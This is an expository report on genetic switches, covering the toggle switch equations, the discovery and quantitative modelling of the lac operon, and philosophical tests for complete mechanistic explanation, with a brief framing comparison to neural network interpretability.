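# Genetic switches explained from their parts, and whether neural networks can be explained the same way

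## What is a genetic switch, and when is one completely explained?

A genetic switch is a stretch of DNA, together with the proteins that bind to it, that turns one or more genes on or off as conditions in a cell change. Bacteria use these switches to make an enzyme only when there is something for it to digest. A virus can use one to lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations and then begin to multiply within minutes. The cells of an animal embryo all carry the same genes, and they become gut, skin or nerve by switching on different ones. From the 1960s onward, biologists analysed a handful of these systems so thoroughly that scientists and philosophers now cite them as proof that part of a living thing can be explained from its molecules. This is a bottom-up explanation, which derives a system's behaviour from its parts, their properties and their connections. Whether an artificial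 neural network can be explained in the same way is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on how complete the biological explanations are.

### How a cell turns a gene up or down

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes one protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into RNA, a process called transcription. The enzyme RNA polymerase binds at a promoter, a short sequence near the start of the gene, then separates the two DNA strands and moves along the gene, building the RNA as it goes. Other machinery then assembles the protein from the RNA copy. A cell can intervene at any of these stages, but the switches discussed here act mostly on transcription.

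The controlling proteins are transcription factors, which bind to particular DNA sequences and change how often the polymerase starts transcribing. A repressor lowers a gene's transcription. In the simplest arrangement, its binding site, the operator, overlaps the promoter, so a bound repressor physically blocks the polymerase. An activator raises transcription, typically by binding beside a weak promoter and touching the polymerase, which then stays on the DNA longer. Small molecules can act on these proteins. An inducer, for example, switches a gene on by binding to its repressor and weakening the repressor's hold on the DNA. Animal genes usually have many binding sites for different factors, spread over hundreds or thousands of DNA letters. Biologists call the DNA that carries these sites the gene's cis-regulatory region.

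This binding is not permanent. Baetu, in *Mechanisms in Molecular Biology*, stresses that even "specific" binding is a matter of degree, and that every molecule also sticks weakly to many others. Chemists measure how specific a binding is by how long the complex lasts on average. A repressor therefore occupies its operator for some fraction of the time, and the gene's output falls by roughly that fraction. Physicists calculate such fractions with thermodynamic models, which give a probability to each way the proteins can occupy the DNA. A single repressor on a single site changes the gene's output gradually, more like a dimmer than a switch. To bring the gene from 90 per cent of its full output down to 10 per cent, the cell needs 81 times as much repressor.

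Cooperativity sharpens the response to changes in concentration. Binding is cooperative when one bound molecule makes it easier for the next to bind, or when the molecules act only in pairs or larger groups. If two repressors must act together, so that the effect depends on the square of their concentration, a ninefold increase in concentration does what would take an 81-fold increase if each repressor acted alone.

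### Two genes that repress each other

To have a memory, a system needs not only a steep response but also feedback, a loop through which a gene's product affects its own production. In 1961 Jacques Monod and François Jacob, who had recently worked out the first gene-control system to be understood, remarked that its known elements could be connected into circuits with any desired degree of stability. McAdams and Arkin (2000) recalled the remark nearly forty years later, when engineers had begun to build such circuits. *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli* (Gardner, Cantor and Collins, 2000) describes one of the first, a switch built in a bacterium from two genes, each of which makes a repressor of the other.

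Let u and v be the amounts of the two repressors. Gardner and colleagues described the circuit with two equations:

du/dt = α₁ / (1 + v^β) − u

dv/dt = α₂ / (1 + u^γ) − v

The first term on the right is production, which equals α₁ when v is absent and shrinks as v accumulates. The second term is loss, since proteins break down and growing cells dilute them. The exponents β and γ describe cooperativity and come from the chemistry. The course notes *Synthetic genetic switches* derive the equations by assuming that β molecules of one repressor (γ of the other) first form a group, which then binds the promoter, and that these reactions are fast enough to stay in balance.

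Suppose that both exponents are 2 and both production rates are 10. Production then equals loss at three points, where the amounts stop changing. At the first, u is about 9.9 and v about 0.1. At the second, the values are the other way round. At the third, both equal 2, but this balance is unstable because a slight excess of u cuts the production of v, which lets u rise further until the system reaches the first point. A slight excess of v leads to the second point in the same way. A cell with the same genes and surroundings can therefore settle in either of two states, depending on its history. This is called bistability.

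When u is high, adding a molecule called an inducer that disables the u repressor flips the toggle. Gene v is no longer repressed, so v rises towards 10 and shuts off gene u. The toggle stays in this state after the inducer is washed out, because v is now abundant enough to keep u low by itself. Engineers describe the toggle as one bit of memory because a brief signal has a lasting effect.

The equations also show when the memory fails. If both production rates equal α and both exponents are 2, u and v can settle at different values only if their product is 1 and their sum is α. Two different positive numbers whose product is 1 always add up to more than 2, so the cell has a single resting state if α is 2 or less. Lecturers at the University of Nottingham (2011) show that raising α₁ and lowering α₂ far enough also leaves only one stable state. If the repressors act singly, with both exponents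 equal to 1, there is only one resting state, however strongly the genes are expressed.

Bistability usually comes from cooperativity, but some circuits are bistable without it. *Emergence of Switch-Like Behavior in a Large Family of Simple Biochemical Networks* reports a computer survey of 40,680 two-gene networks. Of these, 45 had no cooperativity of any kind, and 11 of those 45 were bistable. In these circuits, two proteins compete for the same promoter, and the competition supplies the non-linearity.

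### Three switches and one comparison

Arguments about bottom-up explanation rely mostly on three natural systems. The lac operon is a group of neighbouring genes that lets the gut bacterium *E. coli* feed on lactose, and a repressor keeps it almost entirely switched off until lactose arrives. Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli* and either bursts the cell to release new phages (lysis) or inserts its DNA into the bacterium's and lies dormant (lysogeny). The gene endo16 is active in the developing gut of the sea urchin embryo, and its cis-regulatory region combines the effects of many transcription factors into a single rate of transcription.

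This report compares genetic switches with neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The values the units compute, called activations, vary with the input. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one identifiable computation.

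### What a complete explanation would have to contain

Philosophers of biology have worked for about twenty-five years on what it takes to explain something by its inner workings. In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver then asked what separates a model that explains from one that only gives the right numbers.

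His main example is the nerve impulse. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduced the impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre in detail, but they declined to call the equations an explanation. The equations describe how readily the membrane lets ions through at each voltage and moment, but a lookup table could have done the same, and Huxley said that other equations might have fitted just as well. According to Craver, the explanation came later, when biochemists isolated the protein channels that open and close in the membrane.

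Craver's norms for explanation fall into four groups. An explanation must describe the phenomenon correctly, including the conditions under which it fails to occur, the factors that modify it, and its behaviour in artificial settings that no organism would meet. The parts it names must be real, which means that several independent methods should detect them and an experimenter should be able to use them to change other things. The activities it describes must be causal, in the sense that changing one quantity changes the next. Finally, it must describe how the parts are organised in space and time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this last norm with a heap of sand and a mantel clock. Swapping two grains doesn't change the heap's weight, but one cannot swap the parts of a clock. A repressor's operator is like a clock part because it works by virtue of its position relative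 to the promoter.

An account is "ideally complete" if it contains every relevant feature. Craver thinks few if any models are, and that most fall somewhere between that ideal and a sketch with gaps. The gaps do the most harm when a word hides them, and Craver lists "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "represent" among the words that often do. Arrows in gene circuit diagrams stand for activation or inhibition, and descriptions of neural networks often use "encode" and "represent".

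The standard way to show that a part matters is to remove it, but this doesn't show that all the relevant parts have been found. Geneticists delete a gene and see what goes wrong, and researchers on neural networks do the same when they remove or overwrite part of a network, which they call ablation. Tudor Baetu (2013), in *The Mathematics of Molecular Mechanisms*, pointed out that such an intervention can show that a mechanism is necessary for the phenomenon, but not that it is sufficient. An essential part could be missing from the list, and the experimenter would not notice, because that part was present and working in every experiment.

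Deleting either gene in the toggle removes its two stable states, so both genes are necessary. But a diagram of two genes with two blocking arrows doesn't fully explain the toggle, because the same diagram fits a version in which the repressors act singly, and that version has no memory. The diagram leaves out the exponent and the production rates, which deleting genes would not reveal.

Baetu's remedy, in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2015), is a parameter sufficiency inference. One builds and runs a mathematical model containing only the listed parts, with the properties, arrangement and activities the explanation gives them. If the model produces the phenomenon at the right size and with the right timing, then parts like these can produce it. If it doesn't, the list is missing something or one of the values is wrong. Baetu concedes that a model is a surrogate for the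 cell and that such inferences need careful rules. The most important rule concerns the source of the parameter values, because the inference is much stronger when they have been measured in separate experiments. A modeller who adjusts them until the curve fits has shown only that some set of values would produce the phenomenon, which is the weakness Huxley saw in his own equations.

Simulation isn't the only evidence of sufficiency. In his handbook chapter Baetu adds two kinds of physical reconstruction, one in a test tube from purified components and the other in living cells by genetic engineering. Craver, for his part, puts the value of an explanation in control: someone who has it can tell what would happen if things were different. Together these arguments yield four tests of completeness, which apply to a gene and to a neural network alike:

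1. Researchers have listed the parts and the connections between them.
2. They can calculate the system's output from independently measured values, without tuning those values to the output.
3. They can predict the results of new interventions, ones that nobody had tried when they drew up the account.
4. They can rebuild the behaviour from the parts.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. The squid equations of 1952 allowed excellent calculations while the parts remained unknown. Rebuilding can also succeed without much understanding: if biologists move an intact piece of control DNA into another cell and it still works, they learn that the piece is enough, but very little about how it works. The fourth test is most informative when they put the parts back one at a time.

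### Complete for what?

A system passes or fails these tests only with respect to a stated behaviour. Baetu notes that molecular biologists have traditionally studied millions of cells in bulk, which averages out the differences between them. Later experiments on single cells showed that chance fluctuations were too large to ignore. An account of a switch may therefore completely explain the average output of a culture but explain little about why two sister cells differ.

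The level of detail needs stating too. One can measure how tightly a repressor binds its operator and take that number as given, or try to derive it from the positions of the atoms. Baetu holds that going down a level brings new knowledge but cannot by itself make the higher-level account more complete, because that account only had to show that these parts, with these properties, produce this phenomenon. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanists require the proper parts at the right level but never say well enough which parts and which level those are. The four tests don't answer her objection in principle, but in practice they require anyone who claims completeness to name the behaviour and the parts beforehand.

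Another objection is that explanations shouldn't aim for completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* lists several philosophers, among them Robert Batterman, Collin Rice, Arnon Levy and Mazviita Chirimuuta, who hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation or at least do it no harm. Michael Strevens has built a theory on a related idea. To explain why a window broke, he would start from the full physical story and remove everything that affected only how it broke, leaving only what made the difference between breaking and not breaking. Craver is often the target of such criticism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* record his denial that he ever thought more detail was always better. He had said that an ideally complete description would be unwieldy and would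 illuminate nothing for a human reader.

The toggle equations support the critics' point. They omit the RNA, the machinery that builds the proteins and nearly everything else in the bacterium, which makes it easy to see that the memory vanishes when α falls to 2. But they also omit chance. In the equations, a toggle left alone stays in its state forever, whereas in a real cell, with its limited number of molecules, random fluctuations can flip it, as *Multi-modality in gene regulatory networks with slow promoter kinetics* notes. We can ignore these fluctuations when asking whether two stable states exist, but they mostly determine how long a state lasts, which is one of the main things to explain about a dormant virus.

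## How does the lac operon work, and how was its mechanism found?

*E. coli* feeds on glucose when it can and turns to other sugars when the glucose runs out. To live on lactose, the sugar in milk, it needs proteins that are useless without lactose, and the lac operon makes the supply of those proteins depend on the supply of lactose. The cell transcribes the operon's three genes into a single RNA. The gene lacZ encodes β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits lactose into glucose and galactose. The gene lacY encodes the permease, a membrane protein that carries lactose into the cell. The third gene, lacA, encodes a transacetylase, which had no known use to the bacterium when Monod (1965) looked back on the work in his Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*.

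### How the parts work together

A separate gene, lacI, lies just before the operon and steadily produces a small amount of the repressor LacI. When there is no lactose, LacI binds an operator, O1, at the start of the three genes and keeps RNA polymerase from transcribing them. LacI binds O1 very tightly but not permanently, so every cell contains a few copies of the three proteins. According to *A single mutation in the core domain of the lac repressor*, the system depends on this low level of expression. If a cell had no permease at all, lactose could not get in to turn on the operon.

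When lactose arrives, the few permease molecules bring some of it inside. β-galactosidase splits most of this lactose but rearranges a little into allolactose, a related sugar that is the natural inducer. Allolactose binds to LacI and changes its shape, and LacI comes off the operator. The polymerase can now transcribe the genes, and the cell makes more permease and β-galactosidase.

Glucose acts through an activator, the cyclic AMP receptor protein (CRP, also called CAP). CRP binds beside the promoter when it carries cyclic AMP, a small signalling molecule whose concentration falls as the cell takes up glucose. Glucose also inhibits the permease directly, so less inducer enters. A cell therefore makes little β-galactosidase when glucose is present, even if lactose is plentiful.

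LacI also binds two weaker operators, O2 and O3. A LacI molecule has four subunits and two DNA-binding heads, so it can bind O1 and another operator at the same time, bending the DNA between them into a loop. If one head slips off, the other keeps it close to the DNA, and it soon binds again. The loop between O1 and O2 contains 401 DNA letters.

Biologists were slow to accept this part of the mechanism. *From adjacent activation in Escherichia coli and DNA cyclization to eukaryotic enhancers* recounts that some early genetic results pointed to a weak role for the second operator, but another group could not reproduce them and they went unpublished. Electron microscopy and several biophysical techniques also failed to show LacI moving between sites by binding two at once. Researchers therefore believed for years that O2 and O3 played no part in repression.

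The list may still be incomplete. In *Comprehensive biophysical model of the lac operon*, Patterson, Mischaikow and Gedeon listed ten processes that could affect the genes' output and found that the four standard ones could not reproduce the measured levels of repression. The other six include the polymerase binding to a second, weaker site and bound CRP making some of the loops easier to form.

### Clues from sugars the cell could not use

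In 1940 Monod was growing *E. coli* on pairs of sugars. On some pairs the bacteria grew smoothly, but on others they grew, stopped and then started again. His colleague André Lwoff suspected that the cause was "enzyme adaptation", a little-studied process in which microbes produce certain enzymes only when they meet the substance those enzymes digest. Monod's group later used radioactive labelling to show that the bacteria build the enzyme β-galactosidase from amino acids rather than by remodelling an existing protein.

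Monod and his colleagues used chemical relatives of lactose to test whether lactose prompted this synthesis through contact with the enzyme itself. Some thiogalactosides, in which a sulphur atom replaces an oxygen, were powerful inducers although the enzyme could not break them down. The enzyme readily broke down other compounds that did not induce it. Lactose itself was one of these, which fits the later finding that allolactose is the inducer. Monod concluded that the inducer must act on some other component of the cell.

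Mutants helped identify that component. "Cryptic" mutants made β-galactosidase but could not use lactose. When Georges Cohen and Howard Rickenberg supplied bacteria with a radioactive thiogalactoside, normal cells already exposed to an inducer accumulated the compound, but cryptic cells did not. This is how the group discovered the permease. In "constitutive" mutants, a single mutation caused cells to make β-galactosidase, the permease and the transacetylase with no inducer present, although each protein has its own gene. Monod's group placed the mutation in a fourth gene nearby, i, now called lacI.

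### The test with a second copy of the genes

The mutant form of the i gene might cause the cell to produce its own inducer, in line with a theory of "generalized induction" that Monod had entertained, or the normal form might produce something that blocks the enzyme's synthesis. The two mechanisms would give different results in a cell with one normal and one mutant copy of the i gene. An internal inducer would spread through the cell and switch on both copies of the enzyme's gene, whereas a blocking substance would spread and keep both off.

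Bacteria usually have only one copy of each gene, but during mating a "male" bacterium slowly injects its chromosome into a "female". Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Monod used mating to send normal i and z (lacZ) genes into females with defective versions of both. The females began making β-galactosidase almost at once and at the maximum rate. Production came to depend on the inducer only gradually, as the product of the normal i gene built up. Monod and his colleagues named this product the repressor and concluded that an inducer works by inhibiting an inhibitor. The physicist Leo Szilard had proposed the same idea at a seminar in Paris while they were still unsure how to interpret their first results.

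A repressor acts on a target, so a constitutive mutation might have damaged either one, and in a cell with a single copy of the genes the two kinds of damage look alike. In his Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (1965), Jacob explained how to tell them apart using the analogy of a house with two doors. Each door has its own radio receiver, and two nearby transmitters both send the signal that keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter fails, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver fails, only its own door opens.

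To run this test on bacteria, Jacob's group needed cells that permanently kept two copies of the lac genes. They made these cells using the sex factor F, a separate piece of DNA that can pick up a fragment of the chromosome and carry it into another cell. In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) then combined mutant and normal genes on the two pieces of DNA. Some of their z mutants made a protein that had no enzyme activity but could still be detected with antibodies, so they could measure the output of each copy separately.

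The table shows the outcomes for active β-galactosidase. Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, a genetics textbook chapter, presents the i mutants strain by strain in a similar way. The operator results come from the 1960 paper, and the mutants that cannot respond to inducer come from Monod's lecture.

| First copy | Second copy | Active enzyme without inducer | Active enzyme with inducer |
|---|---|---|---|
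| normal | none | no | yes |
| i broken | none | yes | yes |
| i broken | z broken, rest normal | no | yes |
| operator broken | none | partly | yes |
| operator broken | z broken, rest normal | partly | yes |
| operator and z broken | normal | no | yes |
| repressor cannot bind inducer | none | no | no |
| repressor cannot bind inducer | normal | no | no |

When the only working z gene sits beside a broken i gene, a normal i gene on the other piece of DNA restores control. The i gene's product must therefore travel through the cell, which geneticists call acting in trans. A broken operator leaves the z gene on its own DNA switched on all the time, even if the other piece of DNA has a normal operator. If the z gene beside the broken operator is also broken, and the working z gene is beside the normal operator, the cell makes some inactive protein all the time but makes active enzyme only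 with inducer. The operator thus acts in cis, meaning only on its own DNA molecule, as expected of a site that makes no product.

The last two rows began as a prediction. Monod reasoned that the repressor must be able to bind both the inducer and the operator, and that some mutations should destroy only its ability to bind the inducer. Such a repressor would stay on the DNA whatever the experimenter added, and it would also block a normal second copy of the operon. He and his colleagues isolated two mutants of this kind, and Suzanne Bourgeois later found about twenty more. The account was already doing well on the third test of completeness, the prediction of new interventions, before anyone had seen a repressor.

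### Is position a cause?

In *The operon model and scientific explanation*, Fagan argues that Jacob and Monod's model differs in significant ways from interventionism, the view that to explain an outcome is to find what would change it. The model seems to fit that view because it came from breaking genes and recording the results. Fagan also argues that philosophers should allow mechanistic explanations to have non-causal aspects.

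The cis effect shows why someone might think so. A broken operator frees only the genes on its own piece of DNA from repression, partly because the operator and those genes belong to the same molecule. Belonging to the same molecule is a relation between parts and a whole, whereas the binding of an inducer is an event that causes another event.

An interventionist can fairly reply that Jacob's group did vary this relation. They put the broken operator beside a working z gene in one strain and beside a broken one in another, and the output changed, so position can count as something an experimenter manipulates. But a list of causes and effects that left out the physical layout would not account for the table, so Fagan is right at least that the model explains by arrangement as well as by interaction. Whether we call the arrangement a cause matters less for the four tests, because the first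 already requires the connections as well as the parts.

### What the early model got wrong

Experiments with mutants showed what the repressor did but not what it was made of. Monod compared himself to a police inspector who finds a body with a dagger in its back and can infer that there is a murderer, but not whether he is tall or short. Biologists first suspected RNA, since an RNA molecule could find the operator by pairing with its DNA letters. But the repressor also had to bind selectively to small molecules such as inducers, which proteins do routinely and RNA was unlikely to do.

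Bourgeois, Melvin Cohn and Leslie Orgel settled whether the repressor was a protein by using "nonsense" mutations, which cut short the assembly of a protein. Other mutations, called suppressors, let the cell read past the fault. A suppressor restored a working repressor in some constitutive i mutants, which showed that they carried nonsense mutations. Because nonsense mutations affect only protein assembly, the repressor had to be a protein.

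Monod described this evidence in December 1965 and added that nobody had yet isolated the molecule. Mark Ptashne, who was competing to isolate the repressor of phage lambda, told Gitschier in *Irrepressible* that others had failed for two reasons. He expected a cell to contain extremely little repressor, and because a repressor is not an enzyme, there was no reaction to detect it by. Gilbert and Müller-Hill isolated the lac repressor the following year. In *Isolation of the Lac Repressor* (1966), they identified it as a protein that binds galactosides in a test tube. They also showed that it travels with lac operator DNA in a centrifuge, but only when the artificial inducer IPTG is absent. Biochemists could now directly study a part that Jacob and Monod had inferred from its effects.

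A larger gap was that the model had no activators. In 1965 Jacob still described all control of bacterial genes as inhibition by a regulatory gene, a repressor and an operator. Critics objected that the model allowed only negative control, and later models added activators such as CRP. The omission is striking because Monod's work began with the effect of glucose, which CRP helps to explain. But none of the strains in the table could have exposed it, because CRP was present and working in all of them. Baetu warned that in such cases deleting known parts doesn't reveal a missing one.

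### All or none

The permease is part of a positive feedback loop. It brings inducer into the cell, the inducer releases the operon from repression, and the cell then makes more permease. In cryptic mutants, which lack the permease, β-galactosidase synthesis runs at a constant rate from the moment inducer is added. In normal cells given a low dose of inducer, the rate starts low and climbs.

The loop also makes individual cells differ. Benzer, in *Induced synthesis of enzymes in bacteria analyzed at the cellular level* (1953), used a phage to burst the cells of a culture and measured the enzyme released as more of them burst. If every cell held the same amount, the enzyme released would rise in proportion to the number of burst cells. It did under some conditions, but under others the cells held very unequal amounts.

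Novick and Weiner (1957), in *Enzyme Induction as an All-or-None Phenomenon*, showed that at low doses of inducer a cell was either fully induced or not induced. They also found a "maintenance" concentration, which is too low to switch on uninduced cells but high enough to keep induced cells on. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* explains that, at this concentration, only cells that already have permease can gather enough inducer to stay on. Daughter cells inherit the induced state along with the permease in the mother's membrane. A cell can still lose this state by chance. For example, if its internal inducer falls after division, it makes less permease, and the inducer falls further.

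In *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli* (2004), Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues mapped the conditions under which this memory exists. They put the gene for a green fluorescent protein under the control of an additional lac promoter, so that a cell's green brightness showed how active its operon was. They tracked the activator, CRP, with a red protein made from a promoter that responds to it. The inducer was TMG, a thiogalactoside that the permease imports but the cell cannot digest. They started with cells either fully on or fully off, grew them for 20 hours in different mixtures of TMG and glucose, and photographed about 1,000 cells from each culture.

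Without glucose, cells stayed off below 3 micromolar TMG and came fully on above 30 micromolar. Between these limits, their state depended on whether they had been on or off before. Near the limits, some cells switched at random, which left two groups in the same culture, one more than a hundred times brighter than the other. The culture's average brightness would have risen smoothly and hidden the two groups. Adding glucose moved both limits to higher TMG concentrations. Glucose cut the operon's activity by up to 80 per cent through CRP and TMG uptake by up to 35 per cent through the permease, and the feedback magnified both effects.

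Their mathematical model has three main quantities: the operon's maximum output α, the rate β at which each permease imports inducer, and the repression factor ρ, which is the maximum output divided by the output when every repressor is active. In normal cells ρ was about 170. The model predicted that bistability would disappear if ρ fell below 9.

A short calculation shows where the 9 comes from. Let x be the amount of inducer in the cell, in units of the amount that disables half the repressor, and suppose that the ratio of disabled to active repressor grows as x². The amount of permease y then settles at α(1 + x²)/(ρ + x²), which is α/ρ without inducer and approaches α when inducer is plentiful. The inducer in turn settles at x = βy. Combining the two gives

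x³ − αβx² + ρx − αβ = 0

The cell, like the toggle, is bistable only if the equation has three different solutions. As ρ falls, the range of αβ that gives three solutions narrows until they all merge at a single value r. The left side of the equation is then (x − r)³, which requires αβ = 3r, ρ = 3r² and αβ = r³, so r² = 3 and ρ = 9.

To test the prediction, Ozbudak and colleagues gave cells plasmids, small extra rings of DNA, that carried more copies of the lac promoter and its operator. The extra operators bound LacI, leaving less of it to repress the cell's own lac operon. With about 4 plasmids per cell, ρ dropped to 50 and the cells still switched abruptly. With about 25, ρ dropped to 5 and the cells brightened gradually as TMG increased. This is a clear success on the third test. Success on the second is less clear, because they estimated α, β and ρ by fitting the model to the brightness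 of cells at the switching points, but the fits gave values for TMG uptake and for the binding of LacI to DNA that agreed with earlier measurements.

### Does lactose itself flip the switch?

TMG is convenient because the cell cannot digest it, but that also makes it unlike lactose. A cell that makes more of the lac proteins imports more TMG and so gains inducer. When the sugar is lactose, the cell imports more but also consumes it faster, and β-galactosidase both produces the inducer, allolactose, and breaks it down. The faster consumption and breakdown could cancel the gain from importing more, in which case there would be no memory.

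Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the lac operon is bistable. According to *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007), early studies found bistability with TMG and with a mixture of lactose and glucose, but not with lactose alone. Later experiments with fluorescent cells found it only with TMG. *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* reviews two results that conflict more directly. Afroz and colleagues reported that the strain MG1655 responded gradually to lactose between 1 and 100 micromolar, while Khlebnikov and colleagues reported that the strain D1210 had a bistable response to lactose up to 100 micromolar. Afroz's group attributes a gradual response to rapid digestion with slow transport, and an all-or-none response to slow digestion with rapid transport.

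Differences between strains may explain some of the disagreement, and growth conditions probably matter too. *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* argues that the threshold for switching on depends on how fast the cells are growing. For cells that double every one or two hours, the calculated threshold is a few hundred molecules of lac protein. In earlier single-cell experiments, the same group found that when lactose was present, any lac expression was enough to induce the system in cells that had stopped growing. Growth dilutes a cell's proteins, so a resting cell builds up permease from even slight leaky expression.

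Some modellers argue that bistability with lactose would be useful because the operon could stay off until glucose was nearly gone and then switch on sharply. Evolution might favour bistability for this reason, but that doesn't show that it occurs with lactose. The 2004 map of the operon's response to TMG is well tested, but researchers still dispute how far it applies to lactose, the sugar the operon's enzymes digest.

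### Using the switch before it was quantitative

By the late 1970s, before these questions were answered, engineers were placing foreign genes behind the lac promoter so that *E. coli* would make the proteins on command. The method relies on little more than Jacob and Monod's model. LacI keeps the gene off while the culture grows, and then an inducer such as IPTG, which the cells cannot digest, turns it on.

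The repressor and its operator also work in mammalian cells. In *Identification of an intestine-specific promoter and inducible expression of bacterial α-galactosidase*, researchers put them into cultured cells along with a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The repressor cut luciferase activity about 6.5-fold, and IPTG raised it again about 5-fold. This is a modest success on the fourth test, since two of the operon's parts were enough to rebuild inducible control in a foreign cell. However, the control was much weaker than the roughly 170-fold repression in *E. coli*.

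The recipe fails when an engineer wants every cell to make an intermediate amount of protein. A moderate dose of IPTG can leave some cells at full production and the rest off, because the permease pumps the inducer into cells that are already on. Lactose might allow finer control if Afroz's group is right, but a more reliable fix is to remove the permease, which was also missing from the cryptic mutants that puzzled Monod's group in the early 1950s.

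## How accurately can the lac operon's output be calculated?

Jacob and Monod's model shows that more repressor means less protein, but not how much less. Phillips, Belliveau and colleagues (2018) make this complaint about the textbook diagram of the lac operon in *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments*. The diagram shows when the genes are on or off, but not what happens if a cell has ten times as many copies of the repressor, LacI, or a slightly different operator sequence. Phillips and colleagues reserve "prediction" for a number that an experiment could contradict. Physicists and biologists can now calculate many such numbers, most accurately for a version of the operon much simpler than the natural one.

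### Counting the states of a promoter

When a promoter has one operator that overlaps it, the DNA is always in one of three states: empty, occupied by RNA polymerase, or occupied by a repressor. Only the polymerase state leads to transcription. Thermodynamic models assume that the rate of transcription is proportional to the fraction of time the polymerase spends on the promoter, which Phillips and colleagues call the occupancy hypothesis. To find that fraction, a modeller gives each state a weight and divides the weight of the polymerase state by the sum of all three weights.

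The empty promoter has a weight of 1 by convention. The repressor's weight depends partly on the number of ways to put a repressor on the operator. A LacI molecule that is not on its operator usually sticks loosely to other parts of the chromosome, so the model treats the genome as N identical weak sites, one for each of its 4.6 million DNA letters. The model counts LacI's two DNA-binding heads as separate repressors, so R molecules supply 2R heads. There are about N^(2R)/(2R)! ways to scatter 2R heads over N sites. If one head is on the operator, there are about N^(2R−1)/(2R−1)! ways to scatter the rest. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2R/N, which is the part of the repressor's weight that comes from counting arrangements.

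The weight also depends on energy. Let Δε be the energy of a head on the operator minus its energy on an average site elsewhere, which is negative because the operator holds it more tightly. Statistical physics says that molecules favour the lower-energy position by a factor of exp(−Δε/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The product kT measures the strength of thermal jostling, and it is the natural unit for such energies. A site that binds 2.3 kT more tightly has ten times the weight. The repressor's weight is therefore

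r = (2R/N)·exp(−Δε/kT)

The polymerase's weight, p, has the same form, with its own number of molecules and its own energy. The polymerase occupies the promoter with probability p/(1 + p + r) when there are repressors in the cell and p/(1 + p) when there are none. The fold-change, which is expression with the repressor divided by expression without it, is the ratio of the two:

fold-change = (1 + p)/(1 + p + r)

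Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Tuning transcriptional regulation through signaling*, estimate that p is only about 0.01 for the promoters they use, because the polymerase binds them weakly. Dropping p leaves

fold-change = 1 / (1 + (2R/N)·exp(−Δε/kT))

The polymerase terms cancel out of the formula, so we can calculate how far the repressor turns the gene down without knowing how many polymerases the cell has or how quickly they start copying. Anything else that affects expression equally with and without the repressor, such as the gene's position on the chromosome, also cancels. The formula gives only a ratio, so it cannot be used to calculate how much RNA or protein the cell makes.

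### A calculation with published values

Razo-Mejia and colleagues' strain with the fewest repressors has an average of 22 heads, or 11 LacI molecules, per cell, close to the ten or so in a natural cell. They use a binding energy of −15.3 kT for the main operator, O1. The exponential of 15.3 is about 4.4 million, so the repressor's weight is 22 × 4.4/4.6, or about 21. The fold-change is therefore 1/22, which means the repressed gene's output is about 4.5 per cent of its unrepressed level.

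Keeping p at 0.01 would change this result by about 1 per cent. The binding energy matters much more because it is in an exponent. The published uncertainty of 0.2 kT in O1's binding energy means the result could be anywhere from 0.037 to 0.055, so even a perfect model could predict this strain's output only to within about 20 per cent.

The same formula gives very different results when an engineer replaces O1 with either of the operon's two weaker operators. The last column is for the strain with the most repressors.

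| Operator at the promoter | Binding energy | Fold-change, 22 heads | Fold-change, 1,740 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | −15.3 kT | 0.045 | 0.0006 |
| O2 | −13.9 kT | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| O3 | −9.7 kT | 0.93 | 0.14 |

With few repressors, O3 barely affects the gene, and this helps to explain why biologists were slow to suspect it of doing anything.

### Predicting the number of repressors

Testing the formula requires a promoter with a single operator and a way to vary both R and Δε. Stefan Oehler, Benno Müller-Hill and their colleagues had already built such a system. They removed two of the operon's three operators, placed the remaining one where a bound repressor competes directly with the polymerase, and varied the operator's sequence and the number of repressors. Phillips and colleagues call an arrangement of one operator overlapping one promoter "simple repression". They compare it to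 the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved completely before moving on to heavier atoms.

In *Quantitative dissection of the simple repression input–output function*, Garcia and Phillips (2011) fitted one number for each operator, the binding energy, using a strain whose repressor count they knew. They then used the formula in reverse to calculate the number of repressors in the other strains from the gene's output. They compared these predictions with counts from immunoblots, which use antibodies to measure how much of a protein is in a sample. The comparison covered nearly four orders of magnitude in fold-change and about two in the number of repressors.

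This is a better test than fitting a curve through all the data, because a wrong formula would have given wrong counts in the strains not used in the fit. But the test is narrower than it may seem, because the binding energies were inferred from gene expression in living cells using the formula under test, rather than measured from LacI binding to DNA in a test tube. If the formula left out something that affected every strain alike, the fitted energy would absorb it and the predictions would still be right.

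### Adding the inducer

In a cell with an inducer, only some of the repressors can bind the operator. Razo-Mejia and colleagues calculated how many, using a model that Monod had helped to develop in the 1960s. In this model a protein flickers between two shapes. LacI's active shape binds the operator tightly and its inactive shape binds it weakly. The inducer fits the inactive shape better, so adding it shifts the balance towards inactive repressors. Each head belongs to a pair of subunits with two pockets for the inducer, and at inducer concentration c the fraction of active heads is

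(1 + c/K_A)² / [(1 + c/K_A)² + exp(−Δε_AI/kT)·(1 + c/K_I)²]

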